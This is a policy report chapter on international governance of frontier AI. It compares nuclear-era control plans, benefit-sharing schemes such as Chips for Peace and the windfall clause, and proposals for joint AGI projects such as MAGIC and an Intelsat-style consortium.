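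The kind of help suppliers provide matters as well as the amount. A country that imports fuel depends on the next delivery, but one that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium does not. Article IV blurred this difference because it can cover enrichment and reprocessing plants. Critics quoted by Miller call this a "giant loophole", and Iran used the article to justify its enrichment programme.

In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of plants for making nuclear fuel to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. It later wrote the restriction into some of its cooperation agreements. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reports that, in return for American cooperation, the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to make no nuclear fuel, and Taiwan later agreed to the same.

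Scher and colleagues note that the treaty usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Four failures in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons but would be disastrous for superintelligence if, as they believe, a single uncontrolled system would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

### Chips for Peace

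O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that made three commitments:

1. Safety regulation: each member regulates frontier AI on its own territory to common standards.
2. Benefit-sharing: the members that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
3. Non-proliferation: members act together to keep outsiders from obtaining the most dangerous systems, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

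The commitments support each other. Benefit-sharing compensates members for the burden of regulation, and export controls keep outsiders from ignoring the rules and overtaking members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

The threat of expulsion is credible because the allies control most of the supply chain. O'Keefe estimates that they contribute more than 90 per cent of its value. When he wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

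O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their companies directly. The organisation he proposes would instead set standards for governments to write into their own laws. Its experts would inspect members, members would assess one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to catch lapses. Recipients would choose the form of their benefits, such as cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. He wants recipients involved from the beginning, partly because some developing countries feel that the IAEA's programmes delivered less than was promised.

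He also points out several difficulties. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. The scheme works best if private companies do most of the development and their governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own frontier AI may not regulate itself strictly. China is the largest difficulty. If it builds its own chip industry and does not join, exclusion will be much less effective.

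Free models cause a related problem. A country that can download a capable Chinese model for free will accept only as much restraint as the extra benefit of the club's model is worth. Dennis and colleagues argue more generally that benefit-sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway.

Since 2024, American policy has used parts of this approach without making a general promise to share AI's benefits. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted all countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. By May, before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to offer other countries useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched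 in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Access to AI can evidently attract countries that agree on little else, but it is harder to get them to give something up.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies more on exclusion. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so being allowed a large AI industry would itself be a benefit of joining.

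### The windfall clause

Companies could also promise to share AI's profits before they earn them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that developers commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

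| Part of the profit, as a share of world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on profit in the 1 per cent band and $464 billion on profit in the 20 per cent band, or about $488 billion in all.

The promise is cheap to make early because few companies will ever have to pay. With a 1 per cent chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. That was about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (At exactly 10 per cent interest, the rate they cite, the cost comes closer to $1 billion.)

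The windfall clause began as a way to reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) showed that it might also make a race safer. In their model, companies differ in capability, and each can move faster by taking less care. The winner's safety level, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity, e, measures how bad a company thinks a rival's victory would be, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

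If the winner must donate a share t of the prize, losing matters less. Let d measure how little the companies value the donations, on the same scale. Effective enmity then falls to

e × (1 − t)/(1 − td).

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the winner's safety without a pledge is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so disaster is 75 per cent likely. If the companies pledge 80 per cent of the prize to causes with d = 0.2, effective enmity drops to about 0.19, which is less than the lead, so the winner can be completely safe. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84, and the runner-up's rises from 0.05 to 0.68. The winner does better despite giving away most of the prize, because without the pledge a disaster would probably destroy it.

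The result depends on every serious competitor signing, so Bova and colleagues suggest a pledge that takes effect only when all of them have signed. It also depends on the winner paying, and a company with a large share of the world's income might be able to obstruct the courts that were supposed to make it pay.

OpenAI had an arrangement of this kind, which capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues reported that the company planned to drop the cap to attract investment, and it did so in October 2025, before any windfall had arrived.

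Someone would also have to distribute the funds. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a proposed body that would hold the assets for all of humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. Such payments might make AI fairer, but the clause shares only profit, and a company cannot donate the military and political lead that its state would gain.

### Payments between two leaders

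Suppose two leading states could each get 11 by advancing alone, while a mutual limit on AI would preserve 8 for each. Restraint would have to provide at least 22 in total to match what each could get alone, but the limit provides only 16. If one state paid the other 3, they would have 5 and 11, and the state that paid would have even more reason to cheat. Payments between the two states cannot solve this because they only redistribute the 16.

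A payment helps if the total is large enough but badly divided. If one state keeps 13 and the other 9, the first can pay the second 2 so that both have 11. But the leader usually loses more from a limit on frontier AI than its closest rival does, so the follower would have to pay the leader, which is the reverse of what most people mean by benefit-sharing.

When the total is too small, the missing 6 has to come from gains the agreement makes possible. The lower risk of catastrophe can't make up the difference, because the 11 already accounts for that risk.

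States could create new gains by exchanging things that benefit the recipient more than the giver loses by providing them. If each state gives up 1 to provide something worth 4 to the other, each gains 3 and reaches 11. Software and knowledge suit such exchanges because they are cheap to copy. Two rivals might trade medical discoveries, methods for preventing accidents or tools for repairing insecure software. They could also lift trade restrictions that they had imposed only because of the race.

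The exchange must stop if either side cheats, and it must not help the recipient win the race. These conditions conflict. A state can't take back a medical discovery it has shared, so only the prospect of future discoveries encourages compliance. If it instead shares access to a frontier model, it can cut that access off, but the recipient may learn from it how to build one. The exchange also gives rivals a reason for restraint only if they would be unable or unwilling to make it without the agreement.

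Deposits remove the need to find the missing 6. If each state leaves a little over 3 with a third party and loses it by advancing, cheating is worth less than 8, and an agreement that preserves 8 becomes stable between states that trust each other. Because the deposit acts as a penalty, it requires no new wealth, but it requires a third party that both rivals trust and neither can rob. It also works only if a state that expects to win the race still cares about losing its deposit.

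### Followers are easier to win over

Most countries have no realistic chance of building the first superintelligence. Suppose a follower expects its own frontier programme to be worth 2 after costs. A leader could persuade it to give up the programme by offering access to the leader's models, if that access is worth 3 to the follower. A rival leader would want benefits worth 11 in return for restraint. Giving the follower access may cost the leader very little, and could even bring its companies customers.

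Dennis and colleagues reason similarly that a country might do better by investing less in AI and receiving a reliable share of the benefits than by making a risky attempt to win. But they warn that sharing technology can also bring a follower close enough to the frontier to make racing worthwhile. If the shared models raised the value of the follower's own programme from 2 to 6, the offer of 3 would no longer be enough. The safest benefits to share are useful at home but do little to help train a better model, just as reactor fuel does little to help build an enrichment plant.

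The nuclear bargain was also mainly with countries that trailed the superpowers. Atoms for Peace did not persuade the Soviet Union or the United States to disarm. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal for international control, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. One study in her review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop weapons from spreading. They limited their own arsenals through separate talks, for the reasons the Palme Commission later described.

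For AI, persuading countries behind the leaders to join could reduce the number of dangerous projects and leave a cheating developer with nowhere to move. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that access to advanced models could encourage countries to join a safety regime. They expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, and think rules for smaller rivalries may be more feasible. The United States and China would still need other reasons to reach an agreement.

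### Keeping shared AI from spreading danger

Because AI is dual-use, sharing it might also help someone attack a power grid or design a weapon. Dennis and colleagues add that more developers near the frontier could mean more competition and less time for testing. O'Keefe worries in particular that a state could take shared chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

One answer is to share the use of AI while keeping control of the means of making it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account. A cloud provider can check whether customers are training a large model. Tools for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing a disease, carry less risk than general models.

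These precautions are incomplete. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used ordinary access to its models, so a recipient could learn a lot before anyone closed its account. Strict precautions also make the benefit less valuable, and a country may not give up much for a model that refuses many of its scientists' questions.

### Making future payments credible

A promise to share AI's largest benefits is hardest to believe when it matters most. If one state gained overwhelming power from AI, nobody could force it to keep the promise. Its rival, having given up its own programme years earlier, would have little left to bargain with.

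Ordinary politics can break a promise to share AI's benefits. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. A country that had accepted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in return for restraint would have lost that access during the American export order of June 2026, even if it had broken no rules.

Payments are more credible if they begin early and continue in small steps, so that neither side gets far ahead of the other in keeping its promises. Building power lines and internet connections now would give recipients something they could keep. Dennis and colleagues discuss another option, in which a public fund buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Recipients would then own part of the gains instead of waiting for a donation, though a government could still freeze the shares.

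*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country that leads in AI could assure others about how it would use its power. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for a model's behavior. However, current training methods do not always make models follow their specifications. Outsiders would also need to verify which model the government was using, since it could show inspectors a restricted model while keeping a second, unrestricted one.

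### Who owns the benefits

The American government can't give away OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because it doesn't own them. It could buy access for other countries, as governments and charities buy vaccines for poor countries through Gavi. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar public-private partnership for AI. A government could also tax AI profits and spend the money abroad, but voters might object, particularly if many of them had lost their jobs to AI.

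Companies that want to share profits voluntarily face legal questions because directors have duties to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would probably allow a company to pledge a share of any future windfall, since courts judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare such a pledge to the share options that Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company was small. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but this did not make the original grant improper. The argument gives more protection to a pledge made while a windfall is unlikely than to one made by a company already close to a windfall.

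Buying access at market prices is therefore the simplest method. It also makes the cost of restraint visible, and a legislature that votes on that cost every year can refuse to pay it.

### Recipients want a say as well

When a country is given access to a model, the developer and its government still make the decisions about it. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could come to depend on foreign AI for its public services and then be threatened with losing access unless it changed an unrelated policy. Leading states could also restrict trade that would have spread AI anyway, then present an exemption from the restrictions as a benefit. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that rivalry between the United States and China affects who receives AI's benefits.

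More generous payments do not resolve the conflict between giver and recipient over whether the benefits can be withdrawn. The giver wants to be able to withdraw them, because this encourages compliance, while the recipient wants benefits that nobody can withdraw, such as its own chips, engineers and models, which would also let it leave the agreement.

Shared decisions might prevent a single government from cutting off a country's hospitals from AI services over a trade dispute. Members could vote on whether somebody had broken the rules. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the most powerful members, and Dennis and colleagues call for "sharing governance" as well as products. Few countries have much say at present. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN survey of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that the G7 countries belonged to all seven and 118 countries to none.

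Even if governments can vote on access, one country's companies still decide what they build next. Governments that want a say in that decision would have to share ownership of the laboratory.

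## Building the most advanced AI in a joint international project

A joint project is an internationally governed organisation that develops advanced AI on behalf of several states. Its members share the benefits and jointly make decisions about the most capable models. In principle, this answers both objections to common security for AI, because rivals do not need to race for a system they own together, and private developers no longer do the most dangerous work.

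A joint project also means states do not have to give up the technology. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A share in a joint project might be such a substitute.

Suppose that, in the game from earlier sections with a gain of 15, a joint project gives each of two states the full 15, gives neither a lead and carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state then expects 15 − 10 = 5, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint or the −15 from a race. A state that left to start its own programme would be racing a rival that still had the project, and would expect −15. By contrast, under an agreement that only limits development, a state that cheats gains a lead over a rival that has no such project.

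The danger is that one state seizes the data centres and leaves its partner with nothing. That state would then be advancing alone and could expect a payoff of 11. The joint project would be worth more than that only if it carried a risk below 4 per cent. If the risk is at least 4 per cent, the project's designers must make it impossible to seize, so where they put the machines and who can switch them off matter a great deal.

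### The plans of 1946

Governments first considered such a project for nuclear technology. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, asked five consultants to study how to control nuclear technology. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and senior executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company, so industry had a majority. Historians usually call their study the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

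Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they had started by trying to design an inspection system and had given up. Much of the work on nuclear power was the same as the work on bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge a country's intentions. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would have needed about 300 inspectors, who would have had to check people as well as instruments. They would have pried into industrial secrets, and few good scientists would have wanted such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also have failed to recognise a new kind of plant.

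The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to research on explosives. Countries and companies could keep the rest, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, under some supervision, power reactors whose fuel was hard to use in a bomb. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have to ask what it was for, because the mine would be illegal. Since the Authority would do advanced research, it could attract good scientists and would know what to look for.

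The plan relied on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip, but controlling chips gives less assurance because developers need less computing power every year to reach a given ability. Even for nuclear technology, the consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and they wanted that line constantly reviewed.

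Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but put much more weight on punishment. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto UN penalties, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto when the penalties were for breaking the nuclear rules. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, and he wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

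The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, responded by reversing the order. According to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, since Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to the Authority while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have taken away the American bombs before a control system existed.

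The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none. Kihss (1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026).

A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Soviet records in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. A government can praise joint ownership in public while building its own weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years from 1944 to 1951, found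 that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical".

Equal terms might be easier to negotiate for AI than they were for nuclear weapons in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, because Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones. However, the US government owned its bombs and the factories that made them, while it does not own the leading AI models.

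### MAGIC

The closest AI equivalent of the 1946 plans is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed that only a single facility be able to train models with more than about 10²⁴ operations. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would check that other members did the same. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted two years later has the same limit on operations.

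The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and would have no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo strict background checks and risk prison if they revealed secrets. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded.

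All member states would receive the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share. Members would equitably divide any large profits later made from general-purpose models.

In *Taking control* (2023), Hausenloy and colleagues present MAGIC as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, but they propose no voting rule and set aside whether governments would agree to the scheme. This leaves out the hardest part of the design. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on who would hold a veto or who would disarm first.

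### The framework convention's laboratory

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed commitments to later agreements, called protocols. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed one for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

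1. Negligible risk: no common international rules.
2. Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
3. Tolerable risk: only a joint laboratory may build and run the system.
4. Unacceptable risk: nobody may build the system until safety methods improve.

A council would authorise the laboratory's most advanced work, on the recommendation of a monitoring agency, when the expected benefits to the world justified it. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, the laboratory might have little to do. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it reliably, even the laboratory would hold back.

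Companies would therefore lose only the work that was too risky for them, and the boundary could move as the evidence changed. But the risk is hard to measure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet estimate the risk of a new AI model with similar confidence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimates where scientists disagree, which could put many new frontier models in the third or fourth tier. The United States and China would probably disagree about where a model belonged, and this proposal has no voting rule either.

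### Intelsat and a version for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses communications satellites as a precedent because they had both commercial and strategic value. In the early 1960s the telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite network, mainly for rich countries. The US government wanted a global one that would win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, with half its shares reserved for telecommunications companies and half for the public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

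Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the network. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the technology. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites and earned a return on their investment.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States still needed allies for these decisions but could eventually pass them without European support.

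American control was temporary. New agreements in 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a valuable technology it could have built alone. It is much weaker evidence that rivals would share control. The US government kept the negotiations out of the UN partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them, and the Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971. Armed forces also set up separate satellites for secret communications, whereas an AGI project would have to control the most important military uses.

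Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the model as a draft treaty. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Other members could not train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval.

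| | MAGIC | Framework convention's laboratory | Intelsat in 1964 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state | A core group, then all states | The United States and allies first | Nine founders; others, including China, may join |
| Owners | Member states together | States in the convention | Members, through their investments | Shareholders, including companies |
| Votes | No rule | A council, but no voting rule | By use, with a US majority | By shares, with 52% for the United States |
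| Security | An isolated site and strict secrecy | Few details for the laboratory | Members share technical information | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights |
| Existing companies | May build smaller or specialised models | May build lower-risk models, under licence where necessary | Build the technology under contract | Develop AGI under contract and may buy shares without votes |
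| Revenue | Members share it equitably | A later protocol could divide it | Members earn returns on investment | Profits follow shares, with 10% of shares for countries that keep the rules |

Under the Intelsat plan for AGI, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision on their own. China could buy shares, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on sale, it would have less than half as many votes as the United States and could not block a decision that all the founders supported.

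### What CERN does and does not show

Supporters often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European countries built CERN because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small states. AI costs are rising in a similar way. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a training run of 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030 and would require hundreds of billions of dollars. Its data centre would use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

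CERN also grew in stages, so its members could see one machine work before they paid for a larger one. An AI project could expand the same way.

CERN shows that states can share expensive equipment and keep improving it for decades. Belfield adds that such big scientific projects have included geopolitical adversaries. But these projects have little military value, and scientists can largely decide what to do with them. No company was making large profits from particle colliders when CERN began, so its founders did not have to close or absorb a private industry. The need to share costs is also a weaker argument for a joint project in AI, since private investors expect profits and have been willing to pay.

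### Belfield's case for leaving China out

Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". He argues that frontier AI is a strategic asset and that sharing the facilities with an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft.

The first half of his judgement fits what happened in 2026, when the two governments agreed on talks and an incident channel but no limit on training. The second half depends on what the United States wants from the project. If it wants a lead, giving China access would defeat the purpose. But if it wants to avoid a race, China's access to the jointly owned models is part of the solution, and the remaining danger is that China uses what it learns to build a better model alone.

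Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. His main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and their contributions affect how much technology and access they receive. The United States would consult its partners, who could withdraw, but it would make the final decisions.

Belfield thinks a joint project would also serve American interests. Allies could share the costs, and they have resources that the United States needs, such as Taiwan's chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in France and Scandinavia. If the United States tried to exclude them, they could threaten to support a rival project, though he doubts that Asian allies who depend on American protection would take this threat far.

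Belfield compares the partnership with private projects and a purely American government project. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peace and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The F-35 is not an encouraging example because, as he notes, the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

### Is an allied project still common security?

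The partnership would not provide common security on its own. It would try to stay well ahead of China by restricting China's access to advanced chips. This is close to the strategy Anthropic recommends and contrary to the Palme Commission's principle on superiority. Belfield himself expects China to feel threatened. He thinks a state that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten escalation.

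But an allied project could become one side of a common security arrangement. The Palme Commission wanted two existing alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, to limit the danger between them. In the last phase of Belfield's plan, the partnership would give adversaries evidence about its training runs, such as edited risk assessments, and might open its sites to inspection. He argues that it would be hard to persuade many allies and companies to join a secret surprise attack, which should make a joint project less frightening than a purely American one.

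This reassurance is incomplete, because China might believe that the partnership had no secret training run and still fear what it would do openly with a much better model. Common security would require the partnership to accept limits that China could verify, in return for similar limits on Chinese development. Belfield postpones the agreement with adversaries until the project has absorbed the other Western developers. By then, the project would have its largest lead and perhaps the least reason to accept limits.

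Forethought's plan does more to include China. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and it offers non-members cheap access to models and a share of profits if they stop frontier training. But China would have to stop its most advanced independent work in return for a minority vote, and it would not have the founders' power to shut down the data centres. China could reasonably see these terms as a way to preserve an American lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

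### Keeping secrets from a rival

The worry about spies has a precedent in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British scientist who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. A project with staff from many countries would have more people to watch. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that Americans also spied for the Soviet Union.

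Today's companies are not a secure alternative. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of protection for model weights, on which no company had reached level three by 2024. Level three should stop criminal gangs, but protection against a capable state requires level four or five. At those levels, staff might have to disclose their finances, ask permission to travel and work in cramped rooms without windows. Some would refuse, and research would slow. A government could at least impose the same conditions on everyone, whereas a company that adopted them alone would lose staff to competitors.

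A project that included the rival could speed up the rival's own programme by sharing information with it. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United States would reveal during negotiations might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The committee accepted this risk because the plan would release the most sensitive knowledge only in later stages.

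Stages would help less with AI, because a partner could copy model weights at once, while a state that seized a nuclear plant would still need months to build a bomb. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. This depends on technology that may not work well enough. Somebody has to unlock a model to run it, and whoever controls the data centre where it runs could try to copy it then.

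### Concentrating power and research

A monopoly on the most advanced AI could prevent a race but still threaten the people living under it. Whoever controlled the project might have the power that Katzke and Futerman feared a government could use for a coup. Belfield acknowledges that his partnership might reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one. To limit this danger, he relies on oversight by legislatures and courts and on the project's need to keep the support of several governments. The Manhattan Project had much less oversight, since the US government hid its funding from Congress and even the vice-president.

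Forethought wants stronger protection because the United States would host half the computing power. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres if one country tried to take them over. The training rules would also have to prevent the models from being loyal to any one country or person. The switches might deter an American seizure, but if one leader could use them alone, any founder could threaten to stop the project during an unrelated dispute. Countries outside the founding group would still depend on the founders' good behaviour.

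Centralisation could also make safety research worse. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress than one institution. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although a network would be harder to secure. Under the framework convention, licensed companies could also keep studying less dangerous models.

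These measures would preserve some competition between ideas, but outside researchers would have trouble studying dangers that appear only in the largest models. The project would have to give them access, which would make its work somewhat harder to keep secret. But it could stop to investigate a worrying result without losing customers. A company in a race has less time to test its methods, although it has more freedom to choose them.

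### The time it would take

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for setting up a joint international project quickly. Its members signed their first agreements two years after Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, and the network covered the world five years after that. Forethought attributes this speed to the small number of negotiators and to interim agreements that left the hardest disputes for later.

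A joint project on Intelsat's timetable would take two years to get a treaty. Chinese developers, who are only months behind the frontier in 2026, could move well beyond its current level in that time. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of nine during the talks. A limit of 10²⁷ operations would then have to drop to about 10²⁶ to restrict the same abilities.

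Leaving disputes for later is also riskier with AGI than it was with satellites. Intelsat's European members accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to be stronger in the next negotiation. AGI could instead leave America's partners weaker by the time they negotiate permanent arrangements. Forethought's draft sets the deadline for those arrangements at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

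Forethought thinks the details of a treaty are worth working out now because governments could keep it ready for a crisis. Governments could also stop the largest training runs while they negotiated. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans and building MAGIC on top of them. The joint project would then need an agreement on restraint before it could start, and continued verification to catch members running secret programmes. Although the project could not replace that agreement, its promise of shared benefits might help persuade states to stop.

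### Buying out or compelling the companies

Governments were able to create COMSAT before AT&T had a working satellite network, but frontier AI developers already have products, customers and investors. Belfield estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and he expects fierce legal and political opposition to taking them without full payment. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American share index, so a government that destroyed their expected profits could damage many people's savings.

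Compulsion also has limits. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Belfield prefers to bring companies in as partners who can make money. Later, chipmakers could sell their newest chips first, or only, to the project, making it hard for companies outside it to compete. He presents this as an alternative to a ban, but it would have much the same effect on a company that could not buy the chips.

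Paying companies to take part could also bring back the incentives that the project was supposed to remove. In the earlier example, a company advanced because its profit of 3 exceeded its expected loss. If the project paid it a fixed fee of 3 whether or not training continued, the company would do better to stop when there was danger. If it received a share of the profits instead, stopping would earn it nothing, and it would again want to go ahead. Executives hold much of their wealth in company stock, so they would probably push for a share of the profits.

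## Companies as parties to security agreements

A joint project would absorb or hire the leading developers. A milder proposal leaves them independent and includes them in the agreement between states. Because governments struggle to commit private companies, the companies would make some of the promises themselves. Such a promise is worth little to a rival state unless somebody can enforce it, and whether anybody can depends on the company's role in the agreement.

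### Four roles for a company

| Role | Who takes on a duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nobody | Nobody |
| Signatory | The company, if the text contains real duties | The public, or a court or arbitrator if the text is a contract |
| Regulated party under national law | The company to its government, and the government to other states | Regulators and courts at home; other states can act only against the government |
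| Holder of an international certificate | The company or country that holds it | The body that issues it, and states that refuse to trade without it |

An adviser tells negotiators what is technically possible and promises nothing, as chemical manufacturers did while governments were drafting the ban on chemical weapons.

A company that signs a text alongside governments does not become a party to a treaty, because treaties are agreements between states or international organisations. It makes either a contract or a political promise. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was only a contract.

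Contracts can hold companies to strict terms. After a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions that let the unions take a brand to arbitration. The unions brought two cases, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. No AI developer has signed a similar agreement with a foreign government.

A regulated company doesn't need to sign a security agreement, because its government makes the promise and passes a law to carry it out. A Chinese official who suspected an American developer of a breach could complain to Washington but could not fine the company.

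Certificates work by controlling access. An airline loses business without papers that foreign authorities accept. An AI certificate could cover either a developer or the country that regulates it, and the most detailed proposal is to certify the country.

### Who signed the Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is the fullest attempt so far to make companies signatories. Heads of state and government and company chiefs signed the same text. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that about fifty people joined the discussions by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

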